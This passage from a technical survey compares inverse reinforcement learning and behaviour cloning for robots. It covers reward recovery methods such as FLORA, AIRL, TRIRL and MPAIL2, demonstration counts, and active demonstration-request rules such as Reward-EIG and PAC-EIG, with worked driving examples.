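The proof also implies a limit on what FLORA can learn about a person. If the learned part of the reward cannot change which policy is best, it cannot encode a preference between two ways of succeeding. A separate success-or-failure signal defines the goal, and the learned part only helps the robot reach it sooner. That is enough for opening a box, but a car would not learn how much room its driver likes to leave when passing a truck, because a wide pass and a close pass both count as success.

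### How far five demonstrations go

The team used scripted demonstrations to test FLORA on four simple and four hard tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Robots trained with FLORA's rewards succeeded in 96% of attempts at the simple tasks and 42% at the hard ones. On the hard tasks, the best alternative succeeded about half as often.

The team also trained a real Franka arm with FLORA. After 20 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts at both inserting a peg and opening a box. With ReWiND, a reward model pretrained on large robot datasets, the arm succeeded 5 times at the peg and 8 times at the box after the same practice, and reached 20 out of 20 at both after 40 minutes. When the task was unscrewing a light bulb, the arm succeeded in 9 out of 20 attempts after an hour with FLORA and never succeeded with the alternatives.

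The team then reused the box-opening reward, without retraining it, under changed conditions. The arm practised for 30 minutes in each case.

| Change | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 0/20 | 10/20 | 20/20 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 0/20 | 0/20 | 19/20 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 0/20 | 2/20 | 15/20 |
| Different box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 18/20 |
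| Another different box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 17/20 |

This is good evidence that a learned reward can still work after changes in appearance that make a model trained on images fail. However, the new boxes had the same kind of hinge, and the arm had to learn a new policy each time, so only the reward carried over.

Part of the method's success comes from writing the score as a program. When the team replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same tracked motion, the score followed the progress of successful attempts even more closely (a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.97). But it was worse at ranking successes above failures (its correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60). The network was trained only on successes, and a score that simply rises with time fits those perfectly.

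The results depend heavily on which five demonstrations are used. In a simulated lever task, the correlation with the true ranking for new positions was 0.92 when the demonstrations covered the full range of positions, 0.71 when they covered half and 0.17 when they covered an eighth. Someone who records five nearly identical videos should therefore not expect the same results. Quality mattered less. Three flawed demonstrations among the five did no visible harm, but when all five were flawed, the correlation fell to 0.13. Doubling the number of demonstrations to ten barely helped.

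The team also supplied demonstrations beyond those five to start training the robot's policy, with 5 for the peg and the box and 20 for the light bulb. A person spends about a minute marking the relevant objects for each type of task, and the search for a program takes one to eight hours of computing. FLORA does save human effort on the reward, since nobody had to record dozens of related tasks first. It relies on pretrained language, vision and tracking models that others had already built for general use.

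The method also assumes that the robot never needs to undo progress. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it out and try another angle, but FLORA's progress score penalises the withdrawal. In theory the success signal still makes recovery the best policy, but a robot with only an hour to practise may never discover it. The same problem arises if the demonstrator attaches a table's legs in one order when any order would work.

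### Reward models trained on large robot datasets

ReWiND belongs to a family of models that learn to score progress from large collections of robot recordings. Its aim is to teach a robot a new task from an instruction, with no new demonstrations. Xu, Sun and colleagues, who built a competing system, describe what three of these models need:

| Model | Data collected beforehand | Main drawback, in their view |
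|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | A large shared robot dataset, and demonstrations of 20 tasks in the robot's own environment | Scores become unreliable when the scene looks different |
| SARM | Over 200 hours of demonstrations for a task such as folding T-shirts | The amount of data |
| RoboReward | A large dataset of successes and failures | Needs further training for each task, and gives coarse scores instead of continuous ones |

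Most of the demonstration work behind ReWiND was done by the many people who recorded the shared dataset. A new laboratory can reuse that dataset, but it still has to demonstrate 20 tasks on its own robot. At five demonstrations per task, as in the version that Xu, Sun and colleagues tested, the laboratory has to record 100 demonstrations before the first new task. That can be worthwhile for a laboratory with many tasks to teach, but too much work for somebody who wants a robot to open one type of box.

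SARM's 200 hours are harder to count as a saving because they go into a single kind of task, so they are worthwhile only if a great many robots will fold T-shirts. RoboReward's failures are useful because a model trained only on successes may give high scores to anything that looks like progress. Somebody still has to collect the failures, and Xu, Sun and colleagues report that the extra training for a new task can take eight hours on one graphics processor.

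The box-opening tests on the Franka arm support the complaint about appearance, but they come from FLORA's developers and cover one task.

Some systems need less data because they generate their own examples of failure. ReWiND plays parts of successful videos backwards, so that a gripper appears to lose its hold and the correct score goes down. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same technique in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, because a network trained only on successes would wrongly reward failed states. Their system learns from 30 demonstrations per task. A vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, divides each video into stages such as approaching and grasping, so people don't have to label the stages. The reward rises with progress within a stage and with each completed stage, and it drops to the first stage's level if the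 camera image looks unlike anything in the demonstrations.

### Learning from failed attempts

A robot that practises produces real failures without a demonstrator's help. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses these failures to find *trap states*, which successful demonstrations don't identify as bad. A robot in a trap state can no longer succeed, for example because it has pushed an object off the table.

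This method starts with successful demonstrations and adds the robot's own practice attempts. It labels each state in a success with a positive reward and each state in a failure with a negative one. The labels grow in size during each attempt, on the assumption that the states just before a failure are more likely to have caused it than the earliest ones. In an attempt of 100 steps, with a growth rate of 0.1, the label is 1% of its full size at step 25, 29% at step 50 and almost 100% at step 80. A neural network then learns to predict the labels, and its predictions become the reward.

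In eight simulated environments, the method beat or roughly matched the best of six alternatives. It received five successful demonstrations in a simple maze, ten in two robot-arm tasks and 35 in each of two mazes with traps. In the harder of those mazes, it earned an average return of 201, compared with 114 for the next best method.

The method requires less effort from the demonstrator, but collecting failures is easy and safe only in simulation. With a real arm, someone has to put back the objects it knocks off the table, and crashing a car on a public road to collect data is unacceptable. The method also needs a clear definition of failure. In one maze, the reward allowed the robot to take a shortcut that appeared in no demonstration, which Li and colleagues count as an advantage. It is one if the demonstrator had overlooked the shortcut. But if the demonstrator had avoided it for a reason,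 as a driver avoids passing close to a truck, a reward based mainly on how attempts end will miss the preference that the demonstration was meant to convey.

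## Does recovering a reward need fewer demonstrations than copying the actions?

A robot that recovers a reward often needs fewer demonstrations than one that copies the actions, mainly because it also practises. It uses the reward to score its own attempts, so it can learn from situations that nobody demonstrated, while a robot that copies the actions learns only from the recordings. A fair comparison has to count the practice too, because somebody usually has to supervise it or build a simulator for it.

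### How small errors grow

Suppose a cloned driving policy picks the wrong action in 1% of the states the driver visited, and its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states where it gets every later action wrong. In a manoeuvre of 100 steps, this clone gets 37 steps wrong on average, while a policy that recovered at once from each mistake would get one wrong. If the manoeuvre is twice as long, the clone gets 114 steps wrong and the other policy gets two wrong.

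Steering angles and joint positions are continuous, so the size of an error matters as well as the number of errors. Suppose a policy adds 1 mm of error at every step. The total never exceeds 1 cm if existing error shrinks by 10% per step, but it reaches 1.2 metres after 50 steps if existing error grows by 10% per step.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that cloning can cause this second kind of growth even in a system where deviations normally die out. The proof uses pairs of systems that a learner cannot distinguish from the demonstrations alone. Each has its own expert, and the actions that steady one system destabilise the other. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert closely will therefore fail in one of the two, with error that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

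The proof covers every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, including IRL when the robot cannot practice. So a learned reward alone does not prevent compounding errors. The robot also needs to know how the world responds to its actions, or find out by trying them.

Modern cloning methods avoid some of the problem. A *diffusion policy* generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. With *action chunking*, a robot predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before predicting again. In a simulated system built to be hard to imitate, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy accumulated less error than a plain clone, and that chunking reduced the error further. They also proved that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield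 Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both chunking and spread-out demonstrations. Neither requires the robot to practise, but spread-out demonstrations are harder for a person to record.

### Learning to recover

A robot with a learned reward can find its own way back from a mistake. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, start with a cloned diffusion policy and let it practise. From the demonstrations and these attempts they train a *world model*, which predicts what an action will lead to, and a reward model, which scores how much a predicted state resembles the expert's states. The robot then corrects the clone as it goes:

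1. The clone proposes the next eight actions.
2. A planner adds many random corrections to this plan and uses the world model to predict where each version would lead.
3. It scores the predicted states with the learned reward and shifts its sampling towards the best corrections.
4. The robot carries out the first corrected action and plans again.

From time to time, the researchers retrain the clone on the corrected actions, so that it needs less correction later.

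On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, the system consistently did better than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. It still did better when Jain and colleagues gave the diffusion policy five to ten times as many demonstrations. This is the most direct evidence that practice with a learned reward can replace demonstrations. However, the extra practice took place in a simulator, where a failed attempt takes up no one's time.

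### Turning a discriminator into a reward

Finn, Levine and Abbeel made IRL much less dependent on hand-picked features and repeated planning in 2016 with *guided cost learning*. It trains a neural network as the reward, using the maximum-entropy model, and estimates that model's intractable sum $Z$ from the robot's own attempts:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp R(\tau_j)}{q(\tau_j)}$$

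Here $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability that the robot's current policy produces trajectory $\tau_j$. Dividing by it stops trajectories from counting more just because the robot produces them often. The policy improves along with the reward, so the sample comes to include the high-scoring trajectories that contribute most to the sum.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced the same year, replaces the explicit reward with a discriminator that estimates whether a state and action came from the expert or the robot. With unlimited data, the best possible discriminator is

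$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ measure how often the expert and the robot visit that state and take that action. The robot receives $\log D$ as its reward, improves its policy a little, and the discriminator trains again on the new behaviour.

The driver who passes trucks wide six times in ten, and otherwise stays behind or passes close equally often, shows what this reward means. It depends on what the car is doing at the time:

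| Car's current behaviour | Reward for the wide pass | Reward for either alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | −0.44 | −0.98 |
| Wide pass 90% of the time | −0.92 | −0.22 |
| Same as the driver | −0.69 | −0.69 |

GAIL's reward favours passing wide while the car does so less often than the driver, and switches to favouring the alternatives if the car passes wide too often. Once the car matches the driver, every option earns the same reward. The changing reward can train this car, but a second car trained only on the final reward would learn nothing. GAIL therefore produces a policy without a reusable reward.

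*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), recovers a reward by restricting the form of the discriminator:

$$D = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

When the car matches the driver, $D$ is again one half for every option. This requires $\exp f$ to equal the policy's probability, so $f$ is −0.51 for the wide pass and −1.61 for either alternative, and it still encodes the preference for passing wide. The two $h$ terms can absorb any potential-based shaping, which leaves $g$ as a reward that depends only on the state and is more likely to work in another environment.

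### Keeping the reward and the policy matched

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these adversarial methods are unstable because the policy only ever takes a few steps towards a reward that keeps moving. Classical maximum-entropy IRL is stable because it finds the best policy for each new reward before changing the reward again, but that takes far too long with neural networks. Their algorithm, TRIRL, reaches a matched pair by adjusting the reward to suit the policy:

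1. Train a discriminator and use it to estimate $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, which is positive where the expert goes more often than the robot.
2. Mix this estimate into the current reward with a step of size $\epsilon$.
3. Improve the policy for the new reward, but only within a *trust region*, a limit on how far it may move from the previous policy. A number $\eta$ measures how strongly the limit held it back.
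4. Go back to the old reward and take a smaller step of size $\epsilon/(1+\eta)$.

The central theorem is that the new policy, though only partly trained for the reward in step 2, is exactly optimal for the reward in step 4. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and $\eta$ is 3, for example, the reward moves by 0.05 instead of 0.2. Each round then brings the robot's behaviour closer to the expert's. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, give a similar guarantee that the reward explains the demonstrations steadily better.

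The TRIRL team compared the algorithm with five others on eight simulated walking and running tasks, including two with a humanoid robot. On a scale where 1 is the expert's performance, TRIRL averaged 0.79 and GAIL, the next best, averaged 0.33, which is the reported 2.4-fold gain. All the algorithms learned from the same demonstrations, 30 for most tasks, which came from a trained policy. When the team tried one, ten and 30 demonstrations, TRIRL's performance changed with the number in roughly the same way as that of most of the older methods. The team did not test behaviour cloning, so the gain does not show that IRL needs fewer demonstrations than copying does.

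The experiments do give good evidence that the reward itself is more useful. Diwan and colleagues froze each learned reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch:

| Simulated task | AIRL, original policy | AIRL, new policy | TRIRL, original policy | TRIRL, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
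| Two-legged "half-cheetah" | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

AIRL's rewards were meant to be reusable, but new policies trained on them mostly failed. One likely reason is that a new policy first visits states the old policy never visited, where the reward is untested. TRIRL's rewards also worked better than AIRL's when the body changed. With the ant's front legs shortened and disabled, a new policy scored 0.89 with the TRIRL reward and 0.42 with the AIRL reward. Under Martian gravity, however, the half-cheetah policy scored only 0.30 even with the TRIRL reward.

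### Ten demonstrations and forty minutes of practice

A real robot arm cannot practise for tens of millions of steps, as simulated robots can. Earlier IRL methods typically needed thousands of attempts, according to *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, MPAIL2, needs 100 to 150 attempts on a physical arm, without pretraining, a simulator or a hand-written reward.

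MPAIL2 learns from observations alone. The demonstrations contain camera images and usually the robot's joint positions, but not the operator's commands. As in SAILOR, the robot learns a world model and a reward and plans with both. The world model is trained only on what happened after each action, not on the reward, because the reward changes constantly during learning and would distort the model's representation of the scene.

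The team compared the method with a diffusion policy that was trained to copy the same demonstrations and also received the operator's commands. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Task on a physical arm | Demonstrations | MPAIL2, best saved version | MPAIL2, final version | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 10 | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Pick up an object and place it | 10 | 82% | 68% | 12% |
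| Put a mug on a plate | 15 | 55% | 35% | 34% |
| Push a block, fixed camera only | 10 | 63% | 59% | 26% |

The robot learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes, including the time to reset the scene. In the first few minutes, when the arm missed the object, it carried on with the demonstrated movement, as the clone did. After about ten minutes, it had learned from practice to try the grasp again, although nobody had demonstrated a second attempt or labelled the first one a failure.

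Removing the planner cut the success rate on this task to 16%, and removing the world model too cut it to zero. An advanced reinforcement learning method that received rewards and the operator's commands also never succeeded in the time allowed. MPAIL2's success therefore depended on the planner and world model as well as the learned reward.

The column for the best saved version overstates the method's performance. The team saved the policy every ten attempts, tested the saved versions on the robot and reported the best one. Without those tests, a user would get the final version, which did much worse than cloning at pushing a block and about the same at placing the mug. Finding the best version takes further trials, which the 40 minutes do not include.

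Practice on one task also helped with the next. After learning to push a block in one direction, the arm learned to push it in the other in 20 minutes, compared with 50 minutes from scratch, and reached about the same success rate. The success rate for picking up and placing in a new direction improved from 53% to 94%. The arm carried over everything it had learned, including the world model, so the experiment did not test whether the reward alone would transfer.

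### When the robot can do better than the demonstrator

Copying has a different weakness when the controls limit the demonstrator. With a joystick that moves an arm along one axis at a time, even an expert has to go sideways, then forwards, then down. A robot that copies the expert repeats these detours, although it could move along all three axes at once. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) keep the demonstrator's goal and let the robot find a faster route.

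Their reward measures progress toward the end of a demonstration. A state $k$ steps from the end scores $\delta^k$, with $\delta$ a little below 1, and the robot receives the increase in this score at each step. With $\delta = 0.95$, a state 10 steps from the end scores 0.60 and one 40 steps from the end scores 0.13.

A shortcut passes through states that appear in no demonstration, and earlier versions of this reward gave such states a score near zero. The new method uses the robot's own attempts to score them. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route 40 steps from the end and rejoins it six steps later at a point ten steps from the end. The method labels the states in between as 35, 30, 25, 20 and 15 steps away, so the robot earns reward throughout the shortcut. It does this only where the network's predictions at both ends of the shortcut have low uncertainty, which it tests by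 switching off random parts of the network and checking whether the predictions change.

In a grid where the demonstrator could move only along rows and columns, the robot needed just one 32-step demonstration to find a diagonal route averaging 25.2 steps, compared with 24 for the best possible route. The other methods stayed on the demonstrated path or did worse.

The team also had a physical WidowX arm pick up a cube. The published abstract gives 11 seconds for the task, ten times faster than cloning. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Jain and colleagues report 12 seconds, against 100 for cloning, or about eight times faster. The team trained both policies on 550 demonstrations that people recorded in a simulator with a game controller. The robot also practised in the simulator before the team moved its policy to the real arm. The paper reports completion times for the physical arm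 but no success rate.

This is a large gain from the same human effort, but it gives little evidence about whether recovering a reward needs fewer demonstrations. In a simulated maze, the method did as well with 200 demonstrations as with all 800, but the team did not test cloning with the smaller set. The approach assumes that the task has a clear end state and that faster routes are better.

### What cloning achieves with more data

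The strongest recent evidence for copying comes from a simple task on a cheap robot arm. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. One operator recorded the demonstrations by remote control. Cowling then tested every trained model on the physical arm from the same ten starting arrangements, allowing 30 seconds per attempt.

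ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. Other groups had already trained SmolVLA and π0.5 on recordings from many robots. These two are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
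| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100, it rarely missed or lost the ball. ACT also benefits from action chunking, which means it predicts 100 actions at a time, or about three seconds of movement. Demonstrations lasted 17 seconds on average, so 100 of them contain about 28 minutes of movement.

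Pretraining gave π0.5 a large advantage when there were few demonstrations. It succeeded 70% of the time after 25 demonstrations, or about seven minutes of recordings, not counting the pretraining data.

π0.5 did not improve clearly after that, and ACT overtook it at 100 demonstrations, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Cowling gave each policy a fixed number of training steps, so the models with more demonstrations saw each of them less often. With 200 demonstrations, π0.5 saw each frame only about twice. Longer training might therefore have raised its score.

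Details of the training mattered as much as the amount of data. When Cowling fine-tuned only 0.07% of π0.5's weights instead of about 17%, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. SmolVLA's arm never started moving in almost half of its attempts. The demonstrations began with a pause of nearly three seconds before the operator moved, and some policies apparently learned to wait. Diffusion Policy had the same problem and started moving in only 4% of attempts. After Cowling cut the pause from its training data, it started in 90%. Cloning can therefore perform poorly because of an easily fixed flaw in the recordings or the training settings.

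### Counting the person's time

The two physical studies used different robots and tasks, so their success rates are not comparable. But the human work involved gives a rough idea of when each approach saves effort. Han and colleagues' arm needed ten demonstrations to learn to pick up and place an object, but somebody also had to put the object back by hand after each of about 140 attempts. If a demonstration takes 17 seconds and resetting the scene takes 20, a person could record 65 more demonstrations in those 40 minutes. With that many demonstrations, ACT's success rate on Cowling's task would be somewhere between 45% and 93%.

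If a person has to stand beside the robot while it practises, IRL may save little or no time, though resetting objects takes less skill than demonstrating. It saves much more if the robot can reset the scene itself, or if an accurate simulator already exists. MPG and FLORA, the methods from the previous section that learn from as few as two and five demonstrations respectively, also rely on practice. For a car, the saving depends on having a simulator with realistic traffic.

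Cloning takes less effort when demonstrations are quick to record, the robot will work in the conditions they cover, and practice would be slow or dangerous. A pretrained policy reduces that effort further if the new robot and task resemble those in its training data. Recovering a reward makes more sense when demonstrations are hard to give, when the robot has to recover from mistakes that demonstrators don't make, or when its body or controls differ from the demonstrator's.

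None of these studies compared IRL with a fine-tuned model such as π0.5, the comparison that would matter most to somebody choosing a method today. Jain and colleagues and Han and colleagues compared their methods with diffusion policies trained from scratch, which were also among the weakest in Cowling's study at 12 demonstrations. Cowling did not test IRL. Jain and colleagues point out that their method could start from a pretrained policy and learn to correct it, but they did not try this.

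## When does it help if the robot chooses what it is shown?

A robot can also learn from fewer demonstrations by choosing which ones it gets. This helps most when informative situations are rare in everyday use but easy to set up on request, as in a driving simulator. It helps much less when almost any demonstration would teach the robot something, or when the person would have picked good examples anyway.

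### The request loop

In an *active demonstration request*, the robot chooses the starting situation and the person acts from there. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to IRL. Later methods keep the same loop:

1. Compute the posterior over rewards from the demonstrations so far.
2. Score each possible starting situation by how useful a demonstration from there should be.
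3. Ask the person to demonstrate from the situation with the highest score.
4. Add the answer to the data and return to step 1, until the person's time runs out or the robot has reached demonstration sufficiency.

In this loop, the robot plans only one request ahead, because planning a whole series would mean considering every possible answer to each request, which is intractable. Methods differ mainly in the score they use in step 2, and a bad score can waste the person's time or stop the learning altogether.

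### What one answer is worth

The most direct score is the *expected information gain*, the average reduction in the robot's uncertainty that an answer should bring. Bajgar and colleagues call their version for rewards Reward-EIG:

$$\text{EIG}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid R,s_0}\big[\log p(\tau\mid R,s_0)-\log p(\tau\mid s_0)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward drawn from the posterior, $\tau$ is a trajectory the person might produce from $s_0$ if $R$ were their goal, and $p(\tau\mid s_0)$ is that trajectory's probability averaged over the candidate rewards. The score is high if the candidate rewards predict clearly different behaviour.

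In the truck example, one wide pass left the cautious, moderate and hurried candidates with probabilities of 28%, 45% and 27%. Suppose a simulator can now set up a busier road, where the driver can stay behind the truck (0, 0) or pass it with two units of time saved and two of closeness (2, 2). With β = 1, the candidates predict the following:

| Weights | Score of passing | Probability of passing | Posterior if the driver passes | Posterior if the driver stays |
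|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | −2 | 12% | 5% | 81% |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 88% | 57% | 18% |
| (3, −1) | 4 | 98% | 38% | 2% |

The driver has a 69% chance of passing, averaged over the candidates. The robot's uncertainty about the weights is 1.543 bits before the request. It falls to 1.203 bits if the driver passes and 0.784 bits if the driver stays, for a probability-weighted average of 1.075 bits. The expected information gain is the difference between 1.543 and 1.075, about 0.47 bits.

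If the simulator instead offers two identical empty lanes, every candidate gives each lane a probability of 50%. The posterior then stays the same whichever lane the driver takes, so the expected information gain is zero.

### Where simpler scores go wrong

Older rules score a situation by other measures of uncertainty or risk. The table compares three of these rules with Reward-EIG on the busier road, the identical lanes, and a clear road where passing saves one unit of time with no closeness.

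| Situation | Action entropy (bits) | Policy entropy (bits) | 95% value-at-risk of regret | Reward-EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busier road: (0, 0) or (2, 2) | 0.89 | 1.54 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Two identical empty lanes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear road: (0, 0) or (1, 0) | 0.59 | 1.54 | 0 | 0.04 |

*Action entropy* measures how unpredictable the person's next action is. Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed it in 2023 for requests that ask for whole trajectories. Their rule adds up the entropy of each decision along the way:

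$$\text{score}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{s_t\in\tau} H\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the robot's current prediction of the person's behaviour and $H$ is entropy. This rule picks the identical lanes, because a coin flip is as unpredictable as a choice between two options can be.

For a single decision, the expected information gain equals the action entropy minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if the robot knew the true reward. On the busier road, 0.42 of the 0.89 bits would remain, because the driver is a little inconsistent. With the identical lanes, the whole bit would remain. The action-entropy rule leaves out this subtraction, so it counts a person's indifference as uncertainty about the reward.

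*Policy entropy*, the original rule of Lopes and colleagues, avoids that mistake by measuring how much the candidate rewards disagree about the probability of each action. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal intervals and computes

$$\bar H(s)=-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_{sa}(k)\log\mu_{sa}(k)$$

where $\mu_{sa}(k)$ is the posterior probability that the person's chance of taking action $a$ in state $s$ lies in interval $k$. With ten intervals, the identical lanes score zero, as they should. But the clear road scores as high as the busier one. The three candidates put the chance of passing on the clear road at 73%, 88% and 95%, which fall in different intervals, although they all agree that passing is best. A request there would tell the robot almost nothing about what to do.

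Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a state where one action earns 5 or 7 and the other earns 1. The rule with ten intervals would handle that example correctly, because with their β of 2 the demonstrator picks the first action more than 99.9% of the time in either case, so both probabilities fall in the same interval. The weakness matters mainly for noisy demonstrators, whose action probabilities are spread more widely.

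Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score a state by what the robot's current policy could lose from there:

$$\text{score}(s)=\text{VaR}_{\alpha}\big(V^*_R(s)-V^{\text{robot}}_R(s)\big)$$

This is the value-at-risk from the stopping rule, applied to one starting state at a time. It is highest on the busier road, where the robot would pass and would lose 2 if the driver were cautious. The robot can't lose anything on the clear road or in the identical lanes.

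With the value-at-risk rule, the robot can still ask about the wrong decision, because the risk at one state includes the risk of everything that follows. Suppose a car must choose a lane and then a turning. One lane is worth 2 and the other −2, one turning is worth 10 and the other −10, and the robot has no idea which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the possible loss is 22 from the lane choice and 20 from the turning, so the robot asks about the lane. If the car is equally likely to start at either point, a correct answer about the lane lowers the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas one about the turning would have lowered it to 1. The example adapts one by Bajgar and colleagues, who nevertheless consider the rule a strong option. The problem disappears if the person demonstrates a whole trajectory, since a drive that starts at the lane choice also includes the turning.

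### Asking only about possible mistakes

Reward-EIG gives the clear road a small positive score because the answer gives some information about how strongly the driver values time. But a robot that only has to drive well already has enough information to pass there.

A robot that instead seeks information about its total regret can miss useful demonstrations, because total regret is too coarse a measure. Suppose the robot can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two risky actions, one worth 50 and the other −100, and does not know which risky action is which. It takes the safe one, so its regret is certainly 50. A rule that seeks information about the size of the regret would never request a demonstration, even though the robot is certainly making a mistake that one demonstration would probably correct.

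The PAC-EIG rule of Bajgar and colleagues therefore compares the robot's action with each alternative separately. In every state, it sorts each comparison into one of three classes:

- *Correct*: the alternative is no better than the robot's action.
- *Approximately correct*: the alternative is better by less than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$.
- *Not correct*: the alternative is better by at least that much.

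The threshold contains the factor $1-\gamma$ because small losses add up. If the robot loses at most $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ at every step, its discounted total loss is at most $\epsilon$. The score of a starting state is the information that a demonstration should give about all these classes together:

$$\text{score}(s_0)=I(\tau;\,E\mid s_0,D)$$

Here $E$ is the full list of classes, $D$ is the set of demonstrations so far and $I$ is mutual information. Under this rule, the busier road scores 0.45 bits, while the clear road and the identical lanes both score zero.

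A weighted version of the rule multiplies the possible loss in each state by how often the robot expects to visit that state. This keeps the robot from asking about states it will hardly ever visit.

### A guarantee that learning continues

PAC-EIG comes with a proof that it cannot get stuck. Suppose no policy yet has regret below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The argument then runs as follows:

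1. There must be a state where the robot's action has a probability of at least $\delta/|S|$ of being worse than the best one by $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ or more.
2. The robot chooses the action that is most likely to be optimal, so this action also has a probability of at least $1/|A|$ of being the right one.
3. These two possibilities predict different behaviour. If another action is better by $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, a Boltzmann-rational expert takes it at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$ times as often as the robot's action.
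4. Watching the expert in that state should therefore help to distinguish the two possibilities. The expected gain is at least

$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}$$

The limit on the expected number of requests is the initial uncertainty divided by this minimum. For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, the limit is about 1.5 trillion. In the experiments, the robot could also stay where it was, and this fifth action raises the limit to about 9 trillion.

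The limit is so large because the proof allows for the least informative answer at every step. With the experiment's settings, the factor in step 3 is only 1.04, so the expert might prefer the better action by just 4%. An answer could then provide as little as a third of a billionth of a bit of information. The limit is nearly 200 billion times the 50 requests that were enough in the simulations. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight.

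They describe their guarantee as the first for noisy demonstrators, but Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved one under a different model of noise. Their expert errs at a limited rate, and a disastrous action is as likely as a slightly worse one. The robot starts with a finite list of $N$ candidate rewards and asks about states where the candidates disagree most about the best action, much as a good player of twenty questions splits the remaining possibilities. It identifies the right candidate with probability above $1-\delta$ after

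$$t\ \ge\ \frac1\lambda\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

requests, where $\lambda$ depends on the noise and on how well the available states separate the candidates. Take a task with two actions, an expert who is right 90% of the time and a learner that cautiously assumes 75%. Then $\lambda$ is at most 0.1. In that best case, 93 requests are enough to find one reward among 500 with 95% confidence, and doubling the list adds only seven more. If the available states separate the candidates poorly, $\lambda$ is smaller, and halving it doubles the number of requests. The guarantee also requires that the true reward is on the list and that the candidates divide up the states in a particular orderly way.

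### Results in simulated grids

Bajgar and colleagues compared the rules in three kinds of grid world, with 16 random seeds for each. The demonstrators were simulated and chose actions using the same Boltzmann formula that the learner assumed.

One grid had a "jail" in the corner, a square that the agent could enter but never leave. The robot had to learn the penalties for mud, water and lava. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG both led to an optimal policy within ten requests in all 16 runs. With the action-entropy rule, the robot asked for a demonstration from the jail every time and learned nothing useful. All five actions have the same result there, so the expert chooses at random and the entropy is at its maximum. The identical lanes pose the same problem, but in the jail it occurs at every step of the trajectory.

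In a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting squares, weighted PAC-EIG reduced regret much faster than any other rule. Unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and value-at-risk, so the advantage came from the weighting.

In an 8-by-8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, the two information-based rules beat random choice and the entropy rules and roughly matched value-at-risk. A designer who already uses the value-at-risk rule therefore has little reason to switch, unless the robot will use only a small part of its environment. The action-entropy rule improved little after about 50 requests because it kept choosing states where several actions were similarly good.

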